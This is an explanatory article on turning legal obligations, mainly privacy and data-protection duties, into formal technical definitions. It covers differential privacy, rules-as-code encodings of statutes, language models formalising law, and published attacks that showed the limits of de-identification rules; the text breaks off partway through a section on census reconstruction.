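# Translating legal obligations into formal technical definitions for AI systems

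## What does it take to turn a legal duty into a technical definition?

Laws place many duties on organisations that use software. A hospital has to anonymise records before it shares them, a company has to erase a customer's data on request, and in some places the developer of a powerful AI model now has to assess and reduce the risk of serious harm. Legislators write these duties in ordinary language for people to interpret, but engineers need something more exact to build to, and auditors need something they can check. A *formal definition* is a statement in mathematics or logic that a given system either satisfies or does not. Since the 1990s computer scientists, and more recently lawyers working with them, have written formal definitions for a number of legal duties, mostly in privacy law. In *SoK*, an overview of research on computer science and law, Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) describe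 this kind of translation as one of the field's standard methods.

Nissim (2021) observes in *Privacy* that legal standards often rely on concepts they only partly define, so arguments about whether a technique is good enough tend to lack rigour. Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, for example, obliges service providers to help police decrypt data unless the help would create a systemic vulnerability or be otherwise unreasonable. Feigenbaum and Weitzner note that working out what a systemic vulnerability is takes legal and technical analysis together. Courts could hardly decide every such question. Nissim argues that computer systems already make so many legally significant decisions that human judges could review only a tiny fraction of them.

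Most attempts take a single legal duty and look for a technical property that would satisfy it, which is different from encoding whole statutes as computer programs.

### One duty and the choices inside it

A company may have a duty to "release only anonymous statistics". *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires a 26th employee, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Neither figure names anyone, but together with the headcounts they reveal Rick's salary, which is 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. Whether the company broke its duty depends on several things the duty's wording leaves open.

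A technical definition must specify whether it applies to the published data, the procedure that produced the data, or the effects of publishing it. An engineer could test the data itself. For example, *k-anonymity* requires every record in a table to share its identifying attributes with at least k−1 others, which an auditor can confirm from the table alone. But testing outputs one at a time can miss a problem, as in Rick's case, where each average looks harmless alone. To test the procedure, the auditor has to see the code or a full description of it. A test of effects would check whether anyone came to harm. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) discusses a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises a smoker's premium. The smoker may well be worse off, but the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion if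 that smoker had stayed out of the study. Dwork and Roth therefore do not count the harm as a leak of the smoker's information, though a legislature could reasonably take another view.

The definition also needs an *adversary*, meaning whoever tries to learn about individuals from the release. Rick's colleagues know when he joined and how many people work there. A stranger may know neither, which makes the two averages much safer. Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) describes its adversary through "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person. The only means it names is singling out, which is distinguishing one person from the others in a group. A programmer cannot test a system against an open-ended list, so somebody has to decide what the adversary knows, how much computing power it has and what counts as success.

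A technical definition also needs a tolerance for error. The tolerance cannot be zero if anything useful is to be published, because any accurate statistic carries some information about the people behind it. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) takes students through a series of candidate promises to show why the wording has to be weakened. A promise that the output reveals nothing about an individual that could not be learned without it would forbid the smoking study. The weaker promise is that the output should not reveal *much more* about a person than the same analysis would have revealed without that person's record. The definition must still put a number on "much more". US health-privacy law has a similar gap, since one of its routes to de-identified data requires an expert to determine that the risk of identification is "very small".

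### A worked example: differential privacy

A *dataset* is a collection of records, in the simplest case one per person. A *mechanism* is the procedure that turns the dataset into what the organisation releases, such as a table, a statistic or a trained model. A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, its *parameters*, which a training procedure adjusts until the program fits the data. Training is therefore a mechanism, and releasing the finished model releases data just as publishing an average does. For example, Fioretto and colleagues recount how the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on people's private messages after trying to remove identifying information, and how the chatbot then repeated parts of those conversations to its users.

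*Differential privacy* is the best-known formal definition in this area. It goes back to a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which proposed adding carefully chosen random noise to the true answer before releasing it. The definition judges the mechanism and leaves the designer free to choose how to satisfy it. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private (the Greek letters are epsilon and delta) if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

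Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the mechanism's own random choices. Two datasets are *adjacent* if one can be made from the other by adding or removing one person's record or, in another common version, by replacing one person's record with a different one. The definition means that any output would have been almost as likely if that person's data had been absent or different.

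The parameter ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. When δ = 0, the probability can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, which is close to 1 + ε for small values. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can therefore make an output at most about 10 per cent more likely. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data at all, which gives perfect privacy but makes the output useless. The parameter δ loosens the guarantee slightly. People often read it as the probability that the guarantee fails, and OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, a page from an open-source privacy project, calls that reading useful but not precisely correct. δ is typically around 0.00001 or smaller.

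*Randomised response*, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, illustrates the formula. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how many people have done something embarrassing. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A person whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4.

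The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, and the same holds for the answer "no". Since the formula requires that ratio to be at most e^ε, the smallest ε that works is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. (The comparison here is the exchange version, one true answer swapped for the other.)

Lecture slides from the University of Chicago give a numerical example. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 have the trait. The interviewer would expect 150 "yes" answers from them and 200 from the other 800, for a total of 350. The share of "yes" answers is then y = 0.35, which gives a true share of 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20. The interviewer learns the figure for the group, while any individual "yes" remains deniable, though it carries some information. The odds that a given person has the trait are 1 to 4 before the survey and 150 to 200, or 3 to 4, among those who answer "yes". The odds triple, which is the most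 that ε = ln 3 permits.

If the interviewer asks the same people again with fresh coins, two "yes" answers multiply the odds by 9, and ε doubles to about 2.2. This is an example of *composition*, which concerns how a guarantee changes when someone combines several releases from the same data. Fioretto and colleagues give the general proof that, when δ = 0, the combined ε is at most the sum of the separate ones. An organisation can therefore keep a running total of privacy loss, which the company in Rick's example had no way to do.

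None of this determines which ε is right. If respondents tell the truth with probability p (above one half), then ε = ln(p/(1−p)), the general formula in *Six Statistical Senses* (2022). The table compares ε with the typical error in a survey of 1,000 people, defined as one standard deviation of the estimated share.

| Probability of a truthful answer | ε | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
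| 0.55 | 0.2 | 16 percentage points |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 2.7 percentage points |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.3 percentage points |

All four surveys are differentially private. The top one protects respondents very well but gives the interviewer almost no information, while an answer in the bottom one reveals almost as much as a confession would. So knowing only that a product "uses differential privacy" is little help in judging how well it protects people. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that a vendor may promise its software makes re-identification impossible, and that the lack of standards makes such promises hard to assess. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) to help buyers assess them.

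### Rules, standards and the qualities of a legal definition

Legal theorists have long asked who should pick the number, and when. A *rule* fixes in advance what the law requires, as a speed limit does. A *standard*, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the content to later judgment. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule, if they can find out cheaply what it requires, than a standard whose content emerges only after they have acted. On this reasoning, a rule is worth its cost when a great many organisations face the same question, because the lawmaker has to answer it only once.

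Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, makes explicit that a law's precision is a separate matter from when its content is decided. A law can therefore contain a formal definition and still be a standard rather than a rule. A statute that required differential privacy with ε no greater than 1 would be a rule. One that required it "with an appropriate ε" would be a standard, because a judge or regulator would later have to choose the value of ε, which decides most cases.

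Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws a checklist for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition must not be *over-inclusive*, because covering cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate would violate the principle of proportionality. It must not be *under-inclusive*, missing cases it ought to cover, or the law will be ineffective. It must also be precise and understandable, because people have to be able to find out what the law requires of them. EU law calls this legal certainty, and US courts reach a similar result by treating excessively vague statutes as void. As good legislative practice, Schuett adds that a definition should be practicable, meaning easy to apply with the information normally available, and flexible enough to survive technical progress.

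These qualities conflict with one another. For example, a rule for anonymous statistics might allow only counts over groups of at least 1,000 people. This rule is precise, easy to understand and can be checked in minutes, but it is badly under-inclusive. Dwork and Roth describe an attacker who asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people *not named X* have it. Both counts cover large groups, so the rule allows them, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait. The rule is also over-inclusive, because it forbids a count over 900 people even when enough noise has been added to hide any one person's data.

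Differential privacy has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It catches the two-count attack and is mathematically precise. It is also flexible, because it doesn't refer to any particular technology and holds against adversaries with unlimited computing power and methods nobody has invented yet. But Schuett considers a definition understandable if people without expert knowledge could, at least in principle, apply it, and few of them could apply this one. Its practicability is also doubtful, because an inspector who has only the published table cannot tell whether a differentially private mechanism produced it.

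### Necessary, sufficient, and the idea of a legal theorem

If an engineer shows that a system meets a formal definition, the legal consequences depend on how the definition relates to the legal duty. The two can be related in four ways.

| The definition is… | A system that meets it… | A system that fails it… |
|---|---|---|
| necessary for compliance | may or may not comply | does not comply |
| sufficient for compliance | complies | may or may not comply |
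| equivalent to the duty | complies | does not comply |
| evidence only | is more likely to comply | is less likely to comply |

The law can make a technical definition sufficient by treating it as a *safe harbour*, a specified measure that it accepts as enough but does not require. If a company hires testers to re-identify people in its data and they fail, that is evidence that the data is anonymous, but not proof, because other testers might succeed. Equivalence, where the definition matches the legal standard exactly, would be ideal, but Nissim considers it too ambitious for the GDPR's notion of anonymity because the text does not say which means of identification are "reasonably likely" to be used.

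Nissim's response is to deliberately model a weaker requirement than the legal one. A *legal theorem*, in Nissim's usage, is a formal claim about whether a technique satisfies a legal requirement, based on a proof about a mathematical model of that requirement. The main example is a model of singling out that Nissim built with the computer scientist Aloni Cohen. Under Recital 26, data count as anonymous only if the release prevents singling out. Nissim and Cohen made their version of this requirement easier to satisfy than the one the regulation's drafters probably had in mind. Their adversary has no outside information, and the records are independent draws from a single probability distribution, which real records seldom are. A technique that cannot stop this adversary cannot meet the fuller legal requirement, so the model is *necessary* in the sense of the table. Stopping this adversary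 does not prove that a technique meets the legal requirement, since a real attacker may know more.

Researchers including Nissim have applied the same approach to student records, the right to have personal data deleted, and the question of when the US government can compel someone to decrypt a device.

A legal theorem is open to challenge at the step from its mathematical model to the law. A proof can establish that a technique has or lacks a certain property, but whether the law requires that property depends on what the legal text means. A lawyer who reads "singling out" differently can accept the whole proof and still reject the conclusion. Nissim concedes that other formalisations may emerge from the same text, and in 2021 did not know whether the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, would find the reasoning compelling. Lawyers and computer scientists can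 disagree in good faith because their disciplines start by considering different risks. Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, found that the formal models take account of a much broader set of privacy risks than much legal thinking does.

The method requires writing down the assumptions about the adversary, the data and the tolerance for error, so a lawyer can inspect them and an opponent has to say which one is wrong. Even a model that everyone accepts may not stay accepted, though. US federal guidance on personally identifiable information has changed as researchers found new ways to re-identify people, and under it, information that does not identify anyone today may later count as identifying. The proof would still be valid, but the legal requirement it addressed would have changed.

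## Can the text of a law be rewritten as logic?

The most literal way to make a law exact is to rewrite it, clause by clause, as a computer program that takes the facts of a case and returns the legal result. Researchers have attempted this since at least 1977, when McCarty's TAXMAN system reasoned about US corporate tax. Governments have since adopted the idea as *rules as code*, which means writing a machine-readable version of a law, ideally while drafting the law itself. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle legal exceptions, lists government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany.

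### From citizenship to family benefits

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic in two months, without a lawyer's help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. Under the act's first clause, a child born in the UK is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. In Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules, this becomes something like:

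```
citizen(X) if born_in_uk(X, Date)
          and Date >= commencement
          and qualifying_parent(X, Date)
```

Further rules define a qualifying parent, and the definitions continue down to plain facts, such as dates and places, which the user types in. A version with about 150 rules ran on a small computer of the time, and the whole act needed about 500 rules.

The act also never defines some phrases, such as "good character". Sergot and colleagues assumed that the conditions that use them were met and attached the assumption to the answer, so the program might output that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

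Negation was harder. The act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". But Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualified. A straightforward encoding therefore takes the contrary as shown and denies the child citizenship, which is the opposite of the act's purpose. The team avoided this by asking the user for the negative facts.

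Many statutes state a general rule and then give exceptions, sometimes pages later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language of the same name built around this pattern. The language uses *default logic*, in which a conclusion follows from its conditions unless an exception applies. For example, section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit on selling a main home if the seller owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancel the exemption for people who used it on another sale within the past two years. A Catala programmer writes each exception beside the paragraph it comes from, and the language determines which one prevails.

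The same team encoded the French family benefits system, which takes up 27 articles of the social security code. They compared their program with the official one and found that the official program left out an exemption from the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. The maintainers then fixed the error.

Merigoux and colleagues restrict their method to areas such as taxes, pensions and benefits, where the law already describes a calculation and rarely calls for judgement. Privacy law is harder to rewrite as logic. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) encodes the clauses of two US statutes that govern the disclosure of personal information, 84 from HIPAA, which covers health records, and 15 from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial records. In this encoding, a disclosure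 is lawful if at least one clause permits it and no clause forbids it.

Rewriting rules from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) as logic exposed a probable loophole. The act restricts what an outside company may do with customer data it received from a bank. If that company lawfully passes the data to a second company, the second company did not receive it from a bank, so the restriction does not apply when the second company passes it on.

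The encoding also has gaps where the law depends on someone's state of mind. A hospital may report a death to the police if it suspects a crime. DeYoung and colleagues represent the suspicion with a condition called "believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime" and leave it undefined, so a person has to say whether it is true.

### Article 6 of the GDPR as a formula

A central provision of European data protection law shows how much can depend on such gaps. Under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, an organisation may process personal data only if at least one of six grounds applies. One is consent. The others cover processing that is necessary for a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party. The last ground has two exceptions: it fails if the interests or rights of the person concerned override the organisation's,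 and public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. As a formula:

```
lawful = consent
      or necessary_for_contract
      or necessary_for_legal_obligation
      or necessary_for_vital_interests
      or necessary_for_public_task
      or (legitimate_interest
          and necessary_for_that_interest
          and not overridden_by_persons_rights
          and not official_task_of_public_authority)
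```

Suppose a shop films its customers to deter theft and keeps the footage for 30 days. It hasn't asked for consent, so it relies on legitimate interests.

| Input | Shop's answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Official task of a public authority? | No | A fact anyone can look up |
| Legitimate interest? | Yes, preventing theft | Legal judgement, though an easy one here |
| Necessary for that interest? | Yes | Legal judgement; would three days of footage do? |
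| Overridden by customers' rights? | No | Legal judgement, weighing one side against the other |

With these answers the formula returns "lawful". If a regulator thinks three days would be enough, the third answer changes to "no" and the formula returns "not lawful". The formula works correctly both times, because the shop and the regulator disagree only about an input.

The formula also omits part of the text. Article 6 makes processing lawful "only if and to the extent that" a ground applies, so the filming might be lawful while the last 27 days of storage are not. A yes-or-no formula can express this only if the programmer divides the processing into smaller acts, and how to divide it is a legal question.

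The programmer could try to define "necessary", perhaps by saying that footage is necessary for as long as thefts usually take to come to light. But then somebody has to decide what "usually" means, and whether a shop that checks its stock monthly may keep footage longer than one that checks daily. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that any general term has clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature of language he called *open texture*. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. Hart also argued that lawmakers should not want to remove all doubt in advance, because they cannot foresee every situation. "Necessary" has an unusually large share of doubtful cases, and the GDPR uses it in five of the six grounds.

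### How much of a privacy law can a machine check?

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, estimated what share of HIPAA's conditions could be checked automatically. They divided the conditions in the 84 encoded clauses into objective ones, which a computer can check against an organisation's records, and subjective ones, which need a person. Their algorithm marks each condition as true, false or unknown and returns a shorter formula containing only the conditions it could not settle.

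One example is a policy that an organisation must answer a person's request for their own records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. The algorithm can check the 30-day limit from the dates of the messages, but it cannot check what was "feasible", so it leaves that condition to a human reviewer. In legal theory, the 30-day limit is a rule and "the earliest feasible time" is a standard.

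By their estimate, a computer could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses, and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. In the other 43, about half, people would have to decide more than a fifth of the conditions. The automatic checks also depend on good records. In another example, the sender labels each message with the kind of information it contains, and the computer cannot detect a wrong label.

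### Statutes translated by language models

Encoding law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to cover about 15 per cent of section 121. Researchers have therefore begun to give the work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The results are best where someone can check the answers. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, turned US tax forms and their instructions into programs. The strongest language model was only 66 per cent accurate on its own. The researchers then added a system that checks each program cell by cell against tax returns prepared with human-written software and repairs the errors it finds, and the programs were right on all 51 returns held back for testing. Most legal duties have no such set of correct answers, and a program that runs may still encode the wrong law. *Closing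 the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code written by the model GPT-4.1 was syntactically valid, which means only that it followed the language's grammar.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes using GPT-4 to translate four English rules into a formal logic of obligations. Three of the translations ran without error messages but were wrong. One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, but the code measured the distance along the Earth's surface, ignoring altitude. Another rule applied only to managers' secretaries, but the code never checked whether anyone was a manager. Wiles noticed the three errors only while preparing the paper. The translations came from a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so they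 don't show how often current models make mistakes.

Lawyers may not catch such errors either. Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on 18 law students with no programming experience and planted a bug by reversing an inequality sign. After a short introduction, seven students were willing to certify that the code matched the law, and only two of those seven had spotted the bug. The researchers considered this encouraging for a two-hour session, but this kind of review is a weak safeguard.

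In the broadest recent test, *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each formalised ten provisions of EU law, among them Article 6 of the GDPR. Each formalisation was a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to a single legal result. Another model run matched conditions that meant the same thing, and a logic solver then searched for every combination of facts on which two formalisations gave different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed in at least one possible case.

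The share of structure that two formalisations had in common was almost unrelated to the number of cases on which they disagreed (a rank correlation of 0.09). *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared generated models with one made by hand, and also found some that were similar in structure but often gave different results.

Some of the disagreements were mistakes. In a provision on unfair contract terms, one model joined two conditions with "and" where the directive requires only one of them. Other disagreements reflected real legal disputes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. For a hypothetical system sold to police, four formalisations returned "prohibited" and four "not prohibited", depending on whether they applied the exception to all police use or only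 to data that the police acquired lawfully. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also interpret the exception differently. A better model would probably avoid the misplaced "and", but it could not resolve an ambiguity in the law itself.

Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each article, without the recitals, guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult. They could not verify that conditions were matched correctly, and their method misses any error that all the models share.

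*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the inputs as well. The system turns a regulation into code and a checklist, and a model answers the checklist from the facts of a case. In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 but published the details only in October 2021. A language model without the checklist found no violation, since the agency had published the details. Using the checklist, which included questions about dates, the system identified the delay. Across the AI Act, the GDPR and Korea's privacy law, it beat competing methods by 3.1 to 12.3 points on the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. This is useful evidence that structure helps a model apply the law, but the system does not define the law's vague terms, which a model still has to judge case by case.

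### What the encoding leaves to be defined

Encoding a law helps anyone who must comply with it or challenge it. The Prolog system could display the rules behind each answer, and Catala's interpreter logs the place in the statute that justifies each step, so a family that loses a benefit could find the paragraph behind the decision. The same facts always produce the same result. Drafters can also run test cases before a law takes effect and find loopholes like the one in GLBA while they are still easy to close.

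These advantages depend on someone supplying the right inputs, and programmers may be tempted to hard-code the difficult ones. A programmer who writes that footage is "necessary" for 30 days has turned a standard into a rule without consulting the legislature. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, reports the legal scholar Laurence Diver's argument that such choices need justification at the design stage, because code leaves little room for reinterpretation afterwards. If a court later interprets "necessary" differently, the program will still apply 30 days until someone changes it.

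Leaving the term as an input avoids that problem, but gives an engineer no specification to build from. DeYoung and colleagues did not try to encode GLBA's demand for standards "to ensure the security and confidentiality of customer records" because they considered it too abstract. Anonymisation raises the same difficulty. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and a program can represent that with a single condition, `not anonymous(data)`. But a hospital that wants to publish a table of patient records still needs to know whether the table is anonymous. The answer has to come from outside the logic, either from a list of details to remove, as in one part of HIPAA's de-identification rule, or from a mathematical model of what an attacker could learn.

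## How have de-identification rules held up as technical definitions?

A US hospital that wants to publish patient records without asking the patients has two ways to satisfy HIPAA. The first is *safe harbour*, in which the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers. According to *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), the hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents, and it must cut dates down to the year and put everyone aged 90 or over in a single group. The second way is *expert determination*, in which someone with statistical expertise documents that the risk of identification is very small.

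The list is easy to check, since two inspectors who search a file for birthdays will agree on whether it contains any. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), organisations outside health care use the same 18 identifiers because the rules are simple and the outcome is predictable. But passing the check shows only that certain fields are missing. If a rural clinic treats the only local patient with a rare disease, the diagnosis alone may identify that patient. For such cases, HIPAA also requires that the clinic have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify someone, but an inspector cannot verify this from the file.

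An expert can assess the actual risk and may find that the hospital can safely keep details the list would require it to remove. This costs more, and the answer depends on the expert because the rule doesn't set a number for a "very small" risk.

In 2008 the Department of Education declined to list every detail that might identify a student under FERPA, the law on student records, because it said this was impossible. A school may instead publish data if a "reasonable person in the school community", without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could not identify a student with reasonable certainty. The department's examples show how much this standard leaves to judgement. If pupils and staff know who brought a gun to class, the school may not report that it suspended a student for doing so, even if nobody else in town could tell who it was. Nissim and colleagues point out that later guidance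 from a department contractor contradicts this example by excluding teachers and other staff from the "reasonable person" test. Most states adopted a minimum group size, which is easier to check. By early 2010, 39 of them refused to report on groups of fewer than ten students, although the department does not accept such a minimum as sufficient in every case.

Title 13, the statute that governs the Census Bureau, prohibits it from publishing anything in which someone could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. The statute does not specify how to prevent this, who might try to identify the data, what they might already know, or how much risk is acceptable.

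### Hiding each person in a group

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released the medical records of state employees without their names, addresses or social security numbers, but with each person's ZIP code, birth date and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched those three details to names in the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and so identified people in the medical records. Sweeney estimated that the combination was unique for 87 per cent of the US population in 1990. Rijo reports that Philippe Golle later calculated 61 per cent for the same year and could not explain the difference. Both figures are more than half the population.

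Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity in 1998 as a defence. It starts from the *quasi-identifiers*, attributes that identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. The data holder hides or blurs them until every record matches at least k−1 others. Nissim gives a small example with k = 2:

| Original record | Published record |
|---|---|
| 23456, age 55, female, COVID | 23456, age hidden, female, COVID |
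| 23456, age 42, female, COVID | 23456, age hidden, female, COVID |
| 12345, age 30, male, cystic fibrosis | 1234\*, age 30–39, sex hidden, lung disease |
| 12346, age 33, female, asthma | 1234\*, age 30–39, sex hidden, lung disease |

Someone with a voter register can no longer narrow the search to one row. But anyone who knows that a particular woman from ZIP code 23456 is in the table can still learn that she has COVID, because both matching rows list the same disease. Researchers responded with stricter variants, such as ℓ-diversity, which requires some variety in the sensitive column within each group of matching rows.

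All these definitions depend on somebody choosing the quasi-identifiers correctly. In 2006 Netflix released the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers for a programming competition, without names or details such as birth dates. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that the films a person had rated, with approximate dates, could still identify that person's record. Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99 per cent of subscribers, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. The researchers then matched some records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database.

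Critics concluded that no one can reliably separate identifying attributes from harmless ones. Defenders replied that trained experts can, and that nobody had re-identified people in a dataset that experts had de-identified properly under a strict privacy law.

### Two attacks on k-anonymity

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, tested both sides of that defence. One attack grants the data holder the safest possible choice, which is to treat every column as a quasi-identifier. Suppose a table records whether four people are old and whether they are rich:

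| Person | Original | Published, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | old, rich | old, hidden |
| 2 | not old, not rich | not old, not rich |
| 3 | old, not rich | old, hidden |
| 4 | not old, not rich | not old, not rich |

Every published row matches at least one other, but an attacker who knows that the software hides as little as possible can still conclude that exactly one of persons 1 and 3 is rich. If both had been rich, or neither, their original rows would already have matched and the software would not have needed to hide anything.

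Cohen calls the recovery of hidden detail *downcoding*. He proves that downcoding works against every k-anonymity method that blurs data along a fixed hierarchy (city, state, country) and never blurs more than necessary. On larger tables, it can recover a large fraction of what the method hid. Nissim adds that the attacker needs to know the statistical distribution the records come from but doesn't need a second dataset. The theorem may not cover the software people use, because none of the free packages Cohen reviewed guarantees minimal blurring. Cohen did not test the attack on those packages.

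The other attack used real student records from edX, Harvard and MIT's online learning platform. The universities had published the records after statistical experts k-anonymised them to comply with FERPA. The experts chose k = 5 because the Department of Education describes groups of three as an absolute minimum and suggests five or ten for more protection. Cohen identified three of the students through LinkedIn and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable.

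Three students are too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, but enough to refute the claim that expert de-identification had never failed. The attack required no inside knowledge, since a classmate or employer can also look at LinkedIn. An auditor could have confirmed in minutes that the groups had at least five members and still missed the problem, which was that the experts had misjudged what outsiders could find out.

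k-anonymity also has no guarantee under composition. Two k-anonymous tables about the same people can identify them when someone combines the tables, and Cohen showed that this can happen in real releases.

### FERPA as a game

Nissim and colleagues tried to replace that judgement with a proof. They modelled FERPA as a game between an attacker and a data holder, a format borrowed from cryptography:

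1. The attacker chooses the students' *directory information*, such as names and ages, which FERPA lets schools publish. For each student the attacker also supplies a probability distribution over private facts, which represents what the attacker already believes.
2. The attacker picks one student, say Bill, and a question, such as whether Bill failed an exam.
3. The data holder draws every student's private facts at random from those distributions and runs the computation on the resulting database.
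4. The attacker sees the output and guesses the answer.

An attacker can win by luck, since a blind guess about Bill is right half the time if half the students failed. The researchers therefore compare this game with a second one in which the attacker sees no output. If p is the best chance of winning without the output, a computation protects privacy when no attacker who sees the output can win with probability above p × (1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the chance of winning can rise from 50 per cent to at most 50.5 per cent.

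The limit has to multiply the original chance rather than add to it. Suppose one student in 10,000 has a trait. Adding 0.01 would let the attacker's chance rise from 0.0001 to 0.0101, about a hundredfold, while multiplying by 1.01 would let it rise only to 0.000101.

Wherever FERPA's text was unclear, the researchers chose the interpretation that was stricter for the data holder. They assumed an attacker with unlimited skill and computing power, although the law mentions only a reasonable person. They also let the attacker choose the directory information, which schools choose in practice. The attacker succeeds by learning even partial information, so learning that a student failed is a breach even if the exact mark stays secret. They wanted a model so strict that any computation that meets it would also satisfy every reasonable reading of FERPA.

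They then proved that every differentially private computation passes. The proof moves from the second game to the first in small steps. The data holder first runs the computation on a copy of the database without Bill's record and shows the attacker the result. This cannot help the attacker, because nothing in the copy depends on Bill's private facts. The data holder then switches to the full database. The two databases differ by one record, so differential privacy ensures that no output becomes more likely by a factor of more than e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. The attacker's chance of winning can therefore grow by no more than the same factor.

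The first step works only if students' private facts are independent of one another, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation. For example, if Bill's sister is in the data, a record of her family's low income also reveals his. In the basic game, the attacker must also choose a target in advance. A program that published the full record of one random student out of 10,000 might pass, because it would rarely expose the chosen target. FERPA also requires schools to consider "single or multiple releases", but the basic game includes only one. The article sketches extensions for both cases and states that differential privacy can satisfy the extended definitions too.

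The model allows some kinds of learning by design. An attacker who wrongly believes that 99 per cent of students failed will learn a lot from a published pass rate of 97 per cent. Counting that as a breach would prevent schools from publishing any useful statistic, so the game includes only attackers whose general beliefs are accurate.

Nissim and colleagues leave the choice of ε to future work, so a school could not rely on the theorem until someone had decided how much FERPA allows an attacker's chance of success to increase.

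### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau mostly publishes totals, but combining them can reveal individual data, just as two company averages revealed Rick's salary. Dwork (2026) gives an example with businesses in *An American privacy emergency*. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four businesses, the government publishes only combined headcounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that South Bend's two businesses employ 35 people, the county's two breweries employ 65, and its two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 50. Adding the last two totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 35 employees leaves twice the North Bend brewery's headcount, so the brewery has (65 + 50 − 35) / 2 = 40 employees.

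In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if a system answers enough questions about a dataset of n people, with errors that are small compared with the square root of n, an attacker can work out a yes-or-no attribute for at least 95 per cent of those people.

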